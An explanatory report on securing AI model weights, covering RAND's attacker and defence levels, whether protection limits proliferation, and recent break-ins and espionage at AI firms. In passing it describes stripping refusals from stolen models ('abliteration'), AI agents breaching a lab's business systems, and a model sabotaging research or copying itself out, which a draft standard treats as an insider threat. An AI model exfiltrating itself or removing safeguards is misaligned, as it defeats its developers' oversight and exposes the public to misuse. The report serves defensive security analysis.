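# Protecting AI model weights and training infrastructure, and whether protection can prevent proliferation

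## What model weights are and why firms are urged to guard them

An AI language model consists of a computer program and a very long list of numbers. The program is fairly short, and researchers have published much of its general design. The numbers, called weights or parameters, encode nearly all of the model's abilities. The program converts text into numerical form, combines it with the weights through many layers of multiplication and addition, and produces a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word).

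Training sets a model's weights, starting from random values. The training program gives the model a passage, compares its prediction of the next token with the actual one, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over an enormous body of text. This requires a training cluster, thousands of specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), connected by fast links. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research organisation RAND (2024), gives an estimate of thousands of GPU-years for training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

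A training run lasts weeks or months and chips fail along the way, so the cluster periodically saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints. A late checkpoint can be almost as capable as the finished model, and it may lack the later training that teaches the model to refuse dangerous requests. A firm that guards only the version it sells therefore leaves valuable weights unprotected.

Inference is the use of a trained model to produce answers. The chips that do it must have the weights in memory, and a firm that sells answers to the public needs those chips online around the clock, so it cannot simply keep the weights offline. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights, and customers send their questions to its servers. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download and run on their own machines.

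The size of the file follows from a short formula:

size in bytes = (number of parameters × bits per parameter) ÷ 8

A model with a trillion parameters stored at 8 bits each takes up 1 terabyte. At 16 bits it takes up 2 terabytes, and at 4 bits half a terabyte, with some loss of quality. A terabyte fits on a consumer drive but is hard to move out of a monitored network unnoticed. RAND counts this size as an advantage for the defender, and cites an estimate that GPT-4's weights take up terabytes.

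### What a thief gains and does not gain

According to RAND, someone who copies the file needs only two other things to run the model, the architecture and computing power for inference. The architecture is the arrangement of layers that the weights fit into. It is harder to keep secret than the weights because it is small enough for an engineer to memorize, and a thief might infer it from the structure of the weights anyway. RAND put the cost of inference at under $0.005 per thousand tokens in 2024. At that price, GPT-4's reported training cost would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of output. Theft therefore lets someone use an expensive model without paying to train it.

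The thief can also train the model further on any data and remove its safeguards. The developer of a closed-weight model trains it to refuse some requests, and also filters questions and answers, keeps logs, and employs staff who look for misuse and close accounts. A stolen copy keeps only the trained refusals, and these can be removed. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes "abliteration", a modification that makes a model stop refusing requests, and reports that Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, lists more than 8,000 models under that search term. Those are open-weight models, but the same methods would work on a stolen closed one. The report also says that Anthropic found people using its Claude models in ways that could support biological weapons development, and banned the accounts. It could do so because the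 models run on a system that the company oversees.

Stealing a model's weights does not give the thief any computing power. A thief with few chips can serve few users or run few copies at once, which matters most for a model whose value lies in doing large amounts of work. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power, and stealing weights would not change that ratio. The thief also gets neither the staff who built the model nor the next model, which the victim may already be training. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that weights can reveal some of the methods that produced them. Mostly, though, the thief has a single version of the model, which starts to become outdated from the day of the theft.

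### The early case for security

People worried about this before ChatGPT. In *Information security careers for GCR reduction*, Zabel and Muehlhauser (2019) urged security specialists to work on global catastrophic risks (GCR), including AI. Ladish and Heim (2022) followed up on that post in *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future*, which focused on AI developers. Jeffrey Ladish worked on Anthropic's security team, and Lennart Heim worked on AI governance at the research group GovAI. They expected fierce competition to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broadly human-level abilities or better, and expected states to join in by hacking. They argued that better security would ease the competitive pressure on careful developers and make it harder for careless ones to catch up by stealing.

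They gave three reasons why states would try to steal models: AI might soon bring military advantages, the leading firms held valuable intellectual property, and the idea that AGI has strategic value was already circulating. They added that states act on what they believe, so a government will try to steal a model it wrongly thinks is decisive and leave alone a decisive model whose importance it overlooks.

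Ladish and Heim also thought that it was difficult to keep ordinary criminals out of an AI project, and extremely difficult to keep out a state. The paper that introduced GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, had 31 authors, each with a laptop and some access to the model. They relied on rented cloud machines and an operating-system kernel of over 20 million lines of code, any part of which might contain a flaw. People were an even weaker point than the technology. Ladish and Heim cited the 2020 hijacking of prominent Twitter accounts, in which intruders, probably including teenagers, talked employees into giving up their credentials.

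Their post covers whole organisations and their suppliers. RAND later narrowed the question to the weights, for two reasons. The weights combine all the costly inputs to a model, so they are what a thief would most want. They are also easier to guard than the other ingredients, because few people need to read the full file, whereas many employees need to know the architecture and much training data comes from public sources.

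### The argument in five premises

Put together, the case for guarding weights runs as follows.

1. Whoever holds the weights holds the capability, without the developer's controls.
2. No one can recall a copy.
3. Able attackers want the weights, and present protection would not stop the best of them.
4. Firms can attain adequate protection at a bearable cost.
5. Other routes to the capability are slow enough that guarding the weights changes who has it and when.

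Firms should protect their weights far more than they do now. Stronger protection limits proliferation, the spread of a capability to actors its developer did not choose.

The two halves of the conclusion depend on different premises. If premise 5 were false, a firm might still have good commercial reasons to protect its weights, but the protection would do little to limit proliferation. Premise 4 can also be partly true. If a firm can afford to keep out criminals but not the best intelligence services, the conclusion still holds for criminals.

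Premise 1 is well supported, subject to the reservation above about computing power, and so is premise 2. A firm can cancel a stolen password, but it cannot disable a stolen model file, which works without any contact with its maker. By 2024 RAND had counted at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time. Leaked copies cannot be recalled, but they differ in how far they spread. A copy on a public download site is available to everybody, whereas an intelligence service that steals a model may guard its copy as closely as the developer did, in which case the model has reached only one new owner.

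Premise 3 combines a claim about motive with a claim about defence. Officials have often voiced alarm about motive. Former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July 2026 that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology, according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026). In April, the Office of Senator Banks (2026) had published letters to nine companies that included a question about whether they could prevent Chinese actors from stealing their models. Few cases of stolen weights are known, however, as Alper noted in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, a Reuters report on Representative Ro Khanna's request to five AI companies for records of attempts to steal their weights. The small number is little reassurance, since competent spies leave no trace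 and victims have reasons to keep quiet, but it does mean that the claim about motive rests largely on inference.

RAND concluded in 2024 that protecting an internet-connected model against the most capable attackers was "currently not feasible". RAND grades both attackers and defences on five-step scales, and this judgement concerns the top step. It comes from a study that included interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI firms. It is informed opinion that nobody has tested by experiment, but no one has publicly shown a frontier developer (one whose models are at or near the highest capability of the day) holding out against such an attacker.

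The plausibility of premise 4 depends on how much protection counts as adequate. RAND thought that firms could carry out most of its urgent recommendations within about a year, including keeping all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems and cutting the number of people with access. Measures against the strongest states might take five years to develop and deploy. An anonymous reader with experience at two very large technology firms described in a reply to Ladish and Heim what such measures would involve. The firm would design and make its own hardware and use software mathematically proven to behave as specified. No individual would have full control of any machine, and every change would need approval from more people than could plausibly be moles. The reader thought this would be very expensive and require a lot of time and bureaucracy.

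Tighter security may burden AI firms more by slowing their work than by its expense. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, a Reuters story, quotes former OpenAI researcher Will DePue, who wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" while competition is so tense. The same story reports that in August 2026 an OpenAI executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to work on security infrastructure. OpenAI says that it invests heavily in security and that the code store that worried its staff does not contain the model weights. If the figure is right, a leading firm was willing to divert that many engineers once it felt enough pressure, but the figure doesn't show which attackers their work will keep out.

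Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, doubt that firms can handle the most serious threats alone. They drew on the views of more than 20 leaders from industry, government and civil society, who ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets as the top priority. The paper discloses that three of its authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing to AI developers and could profit from several of the recommendations. However, the top-ranked item is a task for governments, so it seems unlikely to bring the company much business.

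Whether protecting weights can prevent proliferation depends on premise 5, which is the weakest of the premises. RAND says a firm choosing a level of security should consider, among other things, "whether comparable capabilities are already available through other means." A rival can train its own model or hire people who know how. It can also use distillation, which is training one model on another's answers. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* warns that this can pass on abilities without the safeguards. Or some developer may release an equally good model for anyone to download.

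The premise also weakens over time. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that rate held, reproducing a capability after two years would take an eighth as much computing power. 80,000 Hours puts the best Chinese models about six and a half months behind the best American ones. Given that gap, perfect security around an American model would keep its capability from the leading Chinese firms for about half a year, or perhaps longer if those firms depend on theft or distillation to keep up. That delay could matter a good deal if the model is the first able to do something dangerous and defenders need time to prepare. But models as capable as GPT-4 are now free to download, so keeping the weights of a model at that level secret would deny an outsider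 very little.

### Why access to critical infrastructure raises the stakes

The five premises focus on theft of the weights, but an intruder inside one of these firms may be able to reach much more. Microsoft, Google and Amazon, which all received the Senate letters, also run clouds, the rented computers on which other companies and public bodies keep their data and services. Microsoft's president testified in 2024 that Chinese hackers had used the company's systems to launch a wide-ranging attack on federal government networks, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024). That attack did not involve AI models, but the same kind of foothold in the same kind of company can now lead to both government networks and AI models.

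AI agents add a second path. An agent is a model that acts on a user's behalf, for instance by reading mail, changing code or placing orders. To do this it needs credentials, the passwords and digital keys that open the customer's systems. Gekker and colleagues note that models are becoming part of essential infrastructure, and the leaders they consulted ranked rules for what agents may access third in importance. The credentials are stored in the service around the model, not in the weights, so a thief who copies only the weights gets none of them. But an intruder with enough access to the servers to copy the weights may also be able to take customers' keys, or to alter the model so that it misuses them. The Indian Express reports one break-in involving AI accounts, in which three researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI got into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees in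 July 2026 and gained access to some of the company's internal systems.

This part of the case does not depend on premise 5. A firm whose model anyone could download would still have to protect its servers and its customers' keys, and prevent tampering with the copy of the model those customers rely on.

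## Who might steal weights, and how defences are graded

The attackers in premise 3 range from hobbyists to intelligence services with thousands of staff, and a defence that stops a hobbyist may hardly slow an intelligence service. The RAND report *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) introduced two scales that people in the field still use to distinguish these cases. One grades attackers by operational capacity, from OC1 to OC5. The other grades defences by security level, from SL1 to SL5. A system at SL3, for example, should stop OC3 attackers. When Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the work in 2026, they kept the attacker grades and renamed the defence levels WSL1 to WSL5, with a W for weights.

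### How RAND made its list of attacks

RAND relied mainly on its 32 interviews. Eighteen interviewees were current or former staff of frontier AI companies, eight of them in senior security posts. Six worked on information security in government, six worked in the security industry, and two specialised in insider threats. Irregular's summary of the report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, says that Dan Lahav, one of the six authors, is Irregular's chief executive. The conflict of interest described earlier for that security-testing company therefore applies to this report too.

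RAND used the interviews and published sources to compile a list of 38 ways to gain access to model weights. It included a method if it found evidence that the method had worked in a real attack, if most of the experts who commented thought the method new but likely, or if several experts vouched for real cases that they could not make public. A few entries therefore rest on testimony that outsiders cannot check.

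The 38 methods fall into nine categories. Four are ordinary computer intrusion: running unauthorised code, abusing genuine login details, breaking the access control system, and bypassing it, for instance by finding a forgotten copy of the weights. A fifth covers attacks specific to AI, such as tampering with machine-learning software or reconstructing a model from its answers. The other four are access to hard-to-reach data and networks (for example, by wiretap), physical entry, attacks through suppliers, and human intelligence, which includes bribing or blackmailing staff and planting an agent among them.

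RAND gives real precedents for most of the methods. In Operation Triangulation, attackers used four zero-days, flaws unknown to the software's maker, to run their own code on the iPhones of employees at Kaspersky, a security company. Lapsus$, a loose group that included teenagers, specialised in stolen logins. Its members tricked employees and hijacked phone numbers to reach sensitive information at companies including Microsoft, Nvidia and Samsung. Other operations undermined access control itself. The CIA and German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a maker of encryption devices, and weakened its products. More recently, the SolarWinds intruders forged the digital tokens that Microsoft's cloud accepts as proof of identity. None of these operations took model weights, but they show that the methods work against organisations that care about security.

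### Five grades of attacker

RAND defines each grade by the people, time and money behind a single operation, and by what the attacker has to start with.

| Grade | RAND's title | People | Time | Budget | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempts | One, with limited security expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing in place |
| OC2 | Professional opportunistic efforts | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking tools and servers |
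| OC3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; an insider has access instead |
| OC4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, including specialists in spying and physical operations | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, power to intercept communications |
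| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

Each OC level describes an operation, not the organisation that runs it, so a capable criminal group is working at OC2 when it launches untargeted attacks. The strongest states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful at OC5.

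OC3 is the most mixed grade because it covers both crime syndicates and insiders. An insider has far less money and skill than a syndicate, but already has access that the syndicate would have to gain. RAND grouped them because defending against either takes similar investment, though the measures only partly overlap. A firm that is well protected against ten skilled hackers could therefore still lose its weights to a resentful researcher.

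The budgets also understate what a state can do, because they leave out tools it already owns. RAND warns against assuming that an attack using a software flaw priced at $500,000 will cost the attacker $500,000. A state may have found the flaw years ago and can reuse it for very little money.

### Which attackers can do what

Nevo and colleagues score every method from 1 to 5 for each grade of attacker, based on the chance that one operation would succeed. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20 per cent, 2 means 20 to 40 per cent, and so on up to 5, which means more than 80 per cent.

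Social engineering, or tricking people into giving up access, scores 3 for amateurs (OC1), 4 for OC2 and 5 for all higher levels. Finding and exploiting a single zero-day scores 1 for OC1, 2 for OC2, 4 for a crime syndicate (OC3) and 5 for both grades of state operation (OC4 and OC5). Bribery scores 1 for OC1 and OC2, 4 for OC3 and OC4, and 5 for OC5. Getting an agent hired by the firm scores 1 for OC1 to OC3, 3 for OC4 and 5 for OC5. Digital entry into a network with no outside connection scores at most 2 for OC1 to OC4, and 4 for OC5. A military takeover of the site scores 2 for OC5 and 1 for everyone else.

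Nine of the 38 methods score 1 for every attacker below OC4 and higher for at least one grade of state operation. (The figure is eight in the report's text and about a dozen in its summary.) These nine methods include planting staff, bypassing physical entry controls, and side-channel attacks, which read secrets from equipment's radio emissions and other signals. A firm that plans only for criminals has little reason to guard against any of them.

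These scores are expert opinion. RAND asked experts for estimates, showed them draft scores, revised the drafts and held workshops where the experts could debate. Most experts commented on only a minority of the methods, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers. RAND therefore describes the result as a "center of mass" of opinion, not a mathematical average. RAND disregarded experts' claims only where documented attacks contradicted them.

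The table gives no ranges, but RAND describes where the experts differed. They largely agreed about ordinary computer intrusion and about the weaker attackers. They disagreed much more about suppliers, physical entry, human intelligence and all OC4 and OC5 capabilities. They disagreed most about side-channel attacks and bulk access to zero-days. Most agreed that there was large uncertainty about the AI-specific methods. The scores are therefore most reliable for criminals and least reliable for states, the attackers governments worry about most.

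The scores are also easy to misread. They assume the victim has SL1 defences, those of an average technology company, unless the attack targets a particular protection. An attack counts as a success if it brings the thief closer to the weights, and a complete theft may take several such steps. RAND is inconsistent about which attacker it is scoring. A note to the table refers to an arbitrary attacker of the grade, but the accompanying explanation refers to the most capable one. This difference could change a score considerably in a grade as mixed as OC3.

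### Five levels of defence

RAND used the scores to build a benchmark, a list of minimum measures, for each security level. Measures against an attack method start at the level for the lowest grade of attacker for which the method scores above 1. Single zero-days, for example, first score above 1 at OC2, so a firm should start to defend against them at SL2. Each level also includes everything in the levels below it. RAND then adjusted the lists over several rounds of comment from the experts.

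SL1 is roughly what a company gets by using a reputable cloud provider and turning on the standard protections. Staff log in with more than a password and have only the access their job requires. SL2 applies good industry practice throughout the organisation. The weights stay on servers and off laptops, the company keeps track of every copy, staff log in with physical security keys, and outside specialists test the defences. SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level.

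At SL3 the firm has to assume that the attacker is already inside, as an employee or through an unknown flaw. It moves the weights to dedicated machines, cuts the number of people with access, and lets those people use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult. Sensitive actions need approval from more than one person. SL3 adds a programme for detecting insider threats, decoy systems to expose intruders, and two independent layers of security, so that a single failure does not expose the weights.

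SL4 requires four independent layers of security and no longer relies on software alone at critical points. Hardware limits how fast data can leave, and confidential computing prevents the machine's operator from accessing the weights during processing. The firm also vets its investors. RAND expected these measures to reduce convenience and productivity much more than those of the lower levels.

SL5 requires eight layers of security. The weights sit on a completely isolated network except when the model is serving customers. Everyone who enters is supervised, and hardware and software come from the firm itself or from an extremely reliable supplier. The protection should equal what the US government requires for top-secret intelligence. RAND judged this level out of reach in 2024 and thought firms would probably need help from national security agencies to achieve it.

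### An SL3 firm under attack

Suppose a firm has put all the SL3 measures in place, and a criminal group at OC3 decides to steal its best model. The group has ten professionals, several months and up to a million dollars.

The group begins by phishing, sending staff to a fake login page. This often works even when staff confirm logins on their phones, but physical security keys are much harder to get past. The group then buys a zero-day exploit, for which RAND gives market prices between $10,000 and $2.5 million, and takes over an engineer's laptop. The weights are not stored there. The engineer can use the model but cannot easily copy the weights, and a request for wider access needs a colleague's approval. Unusual behaviour also triggers alerts. Bribing the engineer gets the group little further, because the engineer faces the same restrictions as someone using the engineer's account.

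SL3 probably holds in this case, provided the firm has been thorough. RAND points out that one less secure copy of the weights would undo otherwise comprehensive protection. The breach of LastPass, which stores people's passwords, began with a similarly small oversight. Media software on an employee's home computer had a flaw that was still unpatched more than two years after a fix came out.

If a leading state made the same theft one of its top priorities, some of the firm's defences would still help. Up-to-date software closes the known flaws, security keys defeat routine phishing, and a short list of authorised staff gives the state fewer people to recruit. These measures slow the attacker, but an OC5 operation can continue for years.

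The two layers of security are unlikely to last that long. RAND says that an attacker with 50 zero-days is a very different problem from one with two, because so many can defeat software monitoring and a modest number of layers. It cites a Chinese law that requires people to report newly found flaws to the state before they tell the company responsible. The state can also get its own people hired, and a second recruit could approve the first one's requests. This method scores 1 for a criminal group and 5 for the state. The state can also attack through suppliers, which at SL3 need only be about as secure as the firm itself. Once it controls the machines that hold the weights, no hardware limit slows the copying, because RAND introduces that limit only at SL4.

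On RAND's estimates, the state would probably get the weights, and the firm might not find out for years. The firm's main protection is that even the strongest states run very few operations of this size. This protection is limited, because ordinary OC4 operations are far more common and could exploit several of the same weaknesses.

### How far to trust the levels

RAND defines its security levels in terms of likelihood. A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" the attackers its level is meant to stop, or most of them. The wording for SL5 is weaker, since such a system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" top-priority operations. Criminals could therefore still steal weights from a firm at SL3.

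Repeated attempts make this more serious. The rule for building the levels leaves out methods that score 1, but a 1 allows up to a 20 per cent chance of success. If ten groups tried independently and each had a 10 per cent chance, the probability that at least one succeeded would be

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

or about 65 per cent. Real attempts are not fully independent, because a firm that catches one group learns from it. Still, RAND itself says that the combined risk is higher when many attackers try, and a valuable model will attract more than one.

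Critics say graded security documents equate following a policy with being secure. Perfect enforcement protects a firm only if the policy is right, and nobody can foresee every attack when writing one. Organisations also tend to replace an expensive requirement with a weaker one and declare the two equivalent. RAND's wording sometimes leaves room for this. For example, one SL5 measure is "strict limitation of external connections to the completely isolated network", but a network with external connections is not completely isolated.

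RAND calls its benchmarks "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime" and says that they should inform a security team's decisions without replacing them. It concedes that a prescriptive list can distract a firm from its own weaknesses. It chose fixed levels anyway because more flexible frameworks let each firm decide what counts as secure, and firms can reach very different answers. That may be acceptable when only the firm's own money is at stake, but it leaves a government unable to judge a company's security promises.

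RAND's security levels are a good way to grade defences so long as people don't confuse a level with its list of measures. RAND defines each level by which attackers the system stops, and the list is a preliminary guess at what stopping them takes. A firm can therefore carry out every measure on the SL3 list and still fall short of SL3. Tests in which skilled people try to break in provide better evidence. RAND includes these from SL2 upwards, and at SL4 it also includes repeated attempts by the firm to steal its own weights.

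RAND's guess is least reliable for the most capable attackers. Some of its experts thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could be a significant hurdle for an OC5 operation. RAND gives several reasons to think its assessment is too optimistic. States probably have methods that no one outside knows about, and many of the national security experts said the vast majority of major state operations they knew of had never become public. The analysis also assumes a foreign attacker, so it understates the risk to a firm whose own government might raid it.

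The scores have also aged, since they describe what was feasible in 2024. RAND marked seven methods, including social engineering and all five AI-specific ones, as liable to change very rapidly. RAND also counts human staff when grading attackers, but an attacker who can give part of the work to AI systems needs fewer people and less time, so the scores for the lower grades are probably too low by now.

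### Work on SL5 since 2024

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, has tried to turn RAND's top level, SL5, into something a firm could build. About 100 people work on its technical side, including security engineers from frontier AI companies and specialists from government. It published the first draft of its standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), in March 2026. The task force wants SL5 to be possible by 2028 or 2029, and wants a firm to be able to put it in place within six months of deciding to. The draft therefore concentrates on what takes years to arrange, such as buildings, chips with the right security features, and vetted staff.

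Thiergart and colleagues still plan for RAND's OC5 attacker, but their draft covers much more than the weights. It includes research and software that would help a rival build a similar model, the data that goes into a model (which an attacker could poison), and the model's outputs (which a rival could train on). They want to prevent tampering and disruption as well as copying. They count an AI model that tries to sabotage research or copy itself out as a kind of insider, though the draft has no measures specific to that threat yet.

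The draft is also intended for a company close to automating its own AI research. Such a company would get more and more of a model's value from using it internally, so it would lose less by cutting the model off from the internet. The proposed network has no outside connection and serves development, training and internal use. Sealed enclaves within it hold the most sensitive weights and run only code that has passed testing. A model that answers the public over the internet would have to run somewhere else, so the draft does not solve the difficulty RAND describes in protecting models that are online.

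The draft is more concrete than the 2024 benchmark and more explicit about unsolved problems. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help. Screening incoming data for hidden attacks is an unsolved research problem, and they say the best available methods are insufficient against sophisticated adversaries. They are also unsure whether any encrypted long-distance link would be safe from a leading state. If none is, large transfers between sites would have to be made on physical drives, which could rule out training a model across several data centres.

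RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* is more confident about security for running a finished model, as opposed to developing one. It proposes a site with strictly separated parts and one-way data links, which it says firms could build today with proven technologies. Because such a site would have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, not for general use. The paper also calls for detailed design work and prototypes, so its confidence is based on a design and not yet on a working site.

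## Known thefts, break-ins and espionage at AI firms

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by an international panel of experts, found that nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of a closed model's weights as of December 2025. None of the cases made public over the following year changes that finding. The weights known to have leaked, those of Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024, did so after the developers had shared them with outsiders. In other cases, intruders and employees have taken design secrets, recordings of meetings and internal messages, or used a model without permission, or are accused of doing so.

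The strength of the evidence varies between these cases. A jury has convicted one man, another has pleaded not guilty and awaits trial, and several cases rest on what the companies or the intruders have chosen to say.

### Secrets about methods and infrastructure

In early 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details of the company's technology from a forum where employees discussed their latest work. The intruder did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models, according to a July 2024 story in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. Executives told the staff in April 2023 and also told the board. They did not tell the public because the intruder had taken nothing about customers or partners, and they did not tell the FBI because they believed the intruder was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. The public learned of the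 breach more than a year later, only because people who knew about it talked to a reporter.

The case against Linwei Ding is much better documented. Ding joined Google in 2019 as a software engineer and worked on software for its supercomputing data centres. Prosecutors charged him in March 2024. According to ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google*, they alleged that he began copying confidential files about three years into the job and uploaded more than 500 of them to a personal cloud account over roughly a year. The files covered the building blocks of the data centres where Google trains its AI models. He allegedly pasted the material into a note-taking application and converted the notes to PDFs so the uploads would not attract attention. Prosecutors said he was secretly working for two Chinese start-ups at the time, one of which he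 had founded.

Google learned of some of the uploads in December 2023. An internal investigator questioned Ding, who allegedly said he had saved the files as evidence of his work and did not intend to leave. That week, according to the indictment, a colleague scanned Ding's badge three times to make it look as if he was in the building. Ding then booked a one-way ticket to Beijing and resigned by email. Soon afterwards, Google discovered that he had presented his own company to investors at a conference, and the FBI obtained warrants to search his house and cloud account.

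A jury convicted Ding on 29 January 2026 over the theft of more than 2,000 pages about Google's AI infrastructure. Axios' *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets for China* (2026) cites the Justice Department's statement that he had told potential investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. The Wire China reported that a prosecutor told the court his crime was to take Google's technology and then offer to help a foreign government build it. She said it was no crime to leave Google and start a business in China, or to want China to succeed. She also said that Ding had wanted to make himself rich as well as to help government-controlled organisations. On that account, he was an entrepreneur looking for customers rather than an agent whom a state had placed inside a company.

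Nothing Ding took would let anyone run a Google model. Plans for a training cluster help a firm train new models if it also has the chips and staff. But the plans may stay useful longer than a set of weights, because a firm can use the same kind of cluster to train one model after another.

### The recordings at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026 OpenAI's security team found a thumb-sized recording device behind the television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. It was wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the set. The company's leaders used the room for meetings and for briefings with government officials. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI put a camera in the room, which allegedly filmed Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer at the company since July 2025, checking behind the television. Federal agents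 arrested him on 8 or 9 October (reports differ), and OpenAI fired him. The Department of Justice made the case public on 13 October in *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026).

The criminal complaint describes the device, which OpenAI called sophisticated, as a small microcontroller with a microphone and a detachable camera sensor, a model that Amazon sells for $24. Prosecutors allege that Alfozan asked a workplace tool where company leaders and outside partners met, and that someone using a chatbot account linked to his wife asked how to capture audio and encrypt a memory card.

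When prosecutors opposed bail on 23 November, they said they had found hundreds of audio files on the engineer's personal computer, according to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says*, a Bloomberg story. Dozens were recordings of OpenAI meetings or conversations from September, many of them about what "may be trade secrets". He had allegedly sorted the files by date, made AI transcripts of some, and uploaded at least some recordings to Dropbox. His phone held a photograph of what appeared to be the confidential terms of a partnership with another company. Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, which draws on the Financial Times, puts the recordings at more than 160 hours and says they include at least one meeting between OpenAI and a foreign government.

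The filings also describe his contacts with Saudi Arabia, where he is a citizen. Antena 3 reports that he allegedly asked OpenAI's tool Codex for details of the company's meetings with the Saudi communications ministry and with Humain, an AI company backed by the Saudi sovereign wealth fund. Prosecutors say he was in touch with people at the ministry, including the minister, in August and September.

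The indictment of 27 October accuses Alfozan of intercepting oral communications. Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings* notes that it contains no count of trade-secret theft or economic espionage. Prosecutors have said they have no evidence that he acted for a foreign government. He has pleaded not guilty and denies stealing secrets for Saudi Arabia. His lawyers say he has no covert ties to its government and portray him as an overcurious tinkerer. Contact with Saudi officials fits their account as well as the prosecution's, because he was prominent in the circles where Silicon Valley and Saudi Arabia do business.

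A district judge said in November that he was concerned about keeping Alfozan in custody unless the government produced evidence for a more serious charge. The National's *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (2026) reported that another judge then released Alfozan on a $1 million bond. A trial was expected in January. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reported on 3 December that the government would ask a court that day to return him to custody.

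OpenAI said in October that it had "no indications" that Alfozan had improperly accessed or removed weights, source code or customer data. It made that statement within weeks of discovering the device, before prosecutors published their account of his computer. But the evidence prosecutors describe consists of speech and a photographed document. If the allegations are true, an employee collected a leading AI company's plans for about three weeks without needing access to its weights, and the strictest controls on the model files would not have stopped him.

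### Use of a model without its weights

In April 2026, unauthorised people used Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic had offered only to selected organisations because it is good at finding and exploiting software flaws. They got in using both a contractor's access and a breach at a supplier.

Access of this kind gives an outsider much less than the weights would, because the company can still study the logs and close the account. But a developer that restricts a model to prevent misuse relies on controlling who can use it as well as on keeping the weights secret. Someone looking for a flaw in a particular piece of software may need the model for only a few days. The case is therefore a small instance of proliferation, although no weights had to leave Anthropic's control.

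### Internal messages and business systems

A second break-in at Anthropic became public in October 2026. Cathedral, a start-up founded by former members of the US Department of Government Efficiency, broke in while taking part in Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* reports that Cathedral's researchers tried for a few days and failed, and that the AI agents they then used found a way in through third-party business software in less than 12 hours. Abdullahi (2026), in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*, gives the same time and route.

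The agents accessed meeting transcripts, salary and job-offer information, and messages on Slack, the chat service Anthropic's staff use. Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a "limited set" of sales, personnel and IT systems and had seen contact details and basic account records of some customers and partners. It said nobody had accessed source code or weights. It also said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. The two companies disagree about Cathedral's conduct. Anthropic accuses Cathedral of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done.

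Anthropic's account suggests that the barrier between its office systems and its models held, but nobody has said whether the agents tried to reach the weights, so the barrier may not have been tested. The loss of the Slack messages may also have been serious in itself, since an intruder learned about OpenAI's designs from similar conversations in 2023. Zvi Mowshowitz, in his newsletter thezvi, called the Slack breach the scariest of the hacks in the news that week and noted that OpenAI also does much of its work on Slack. A flaw in Slack could therefore expose internal discussions at both Anthropic and OpenAI.

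The security firm Hacktron AI used a similar approach to break into OpenAI's systems, and described the break-in in a September 2026 blog post. CBS News' *AI security experts say they used Claude to hack ChatGPT* reports that the researchers used Anthropic's Claude to get into an OpenAI employee's ChatGPT account, and went from the first flaw to code repository access in under 72 hours. They obtained information on where OpenAI stored and managed its source code, and entered a discussion forum. After they reported the flaw, OpenAI paid them $6,500 and narrowed the permissions involved.

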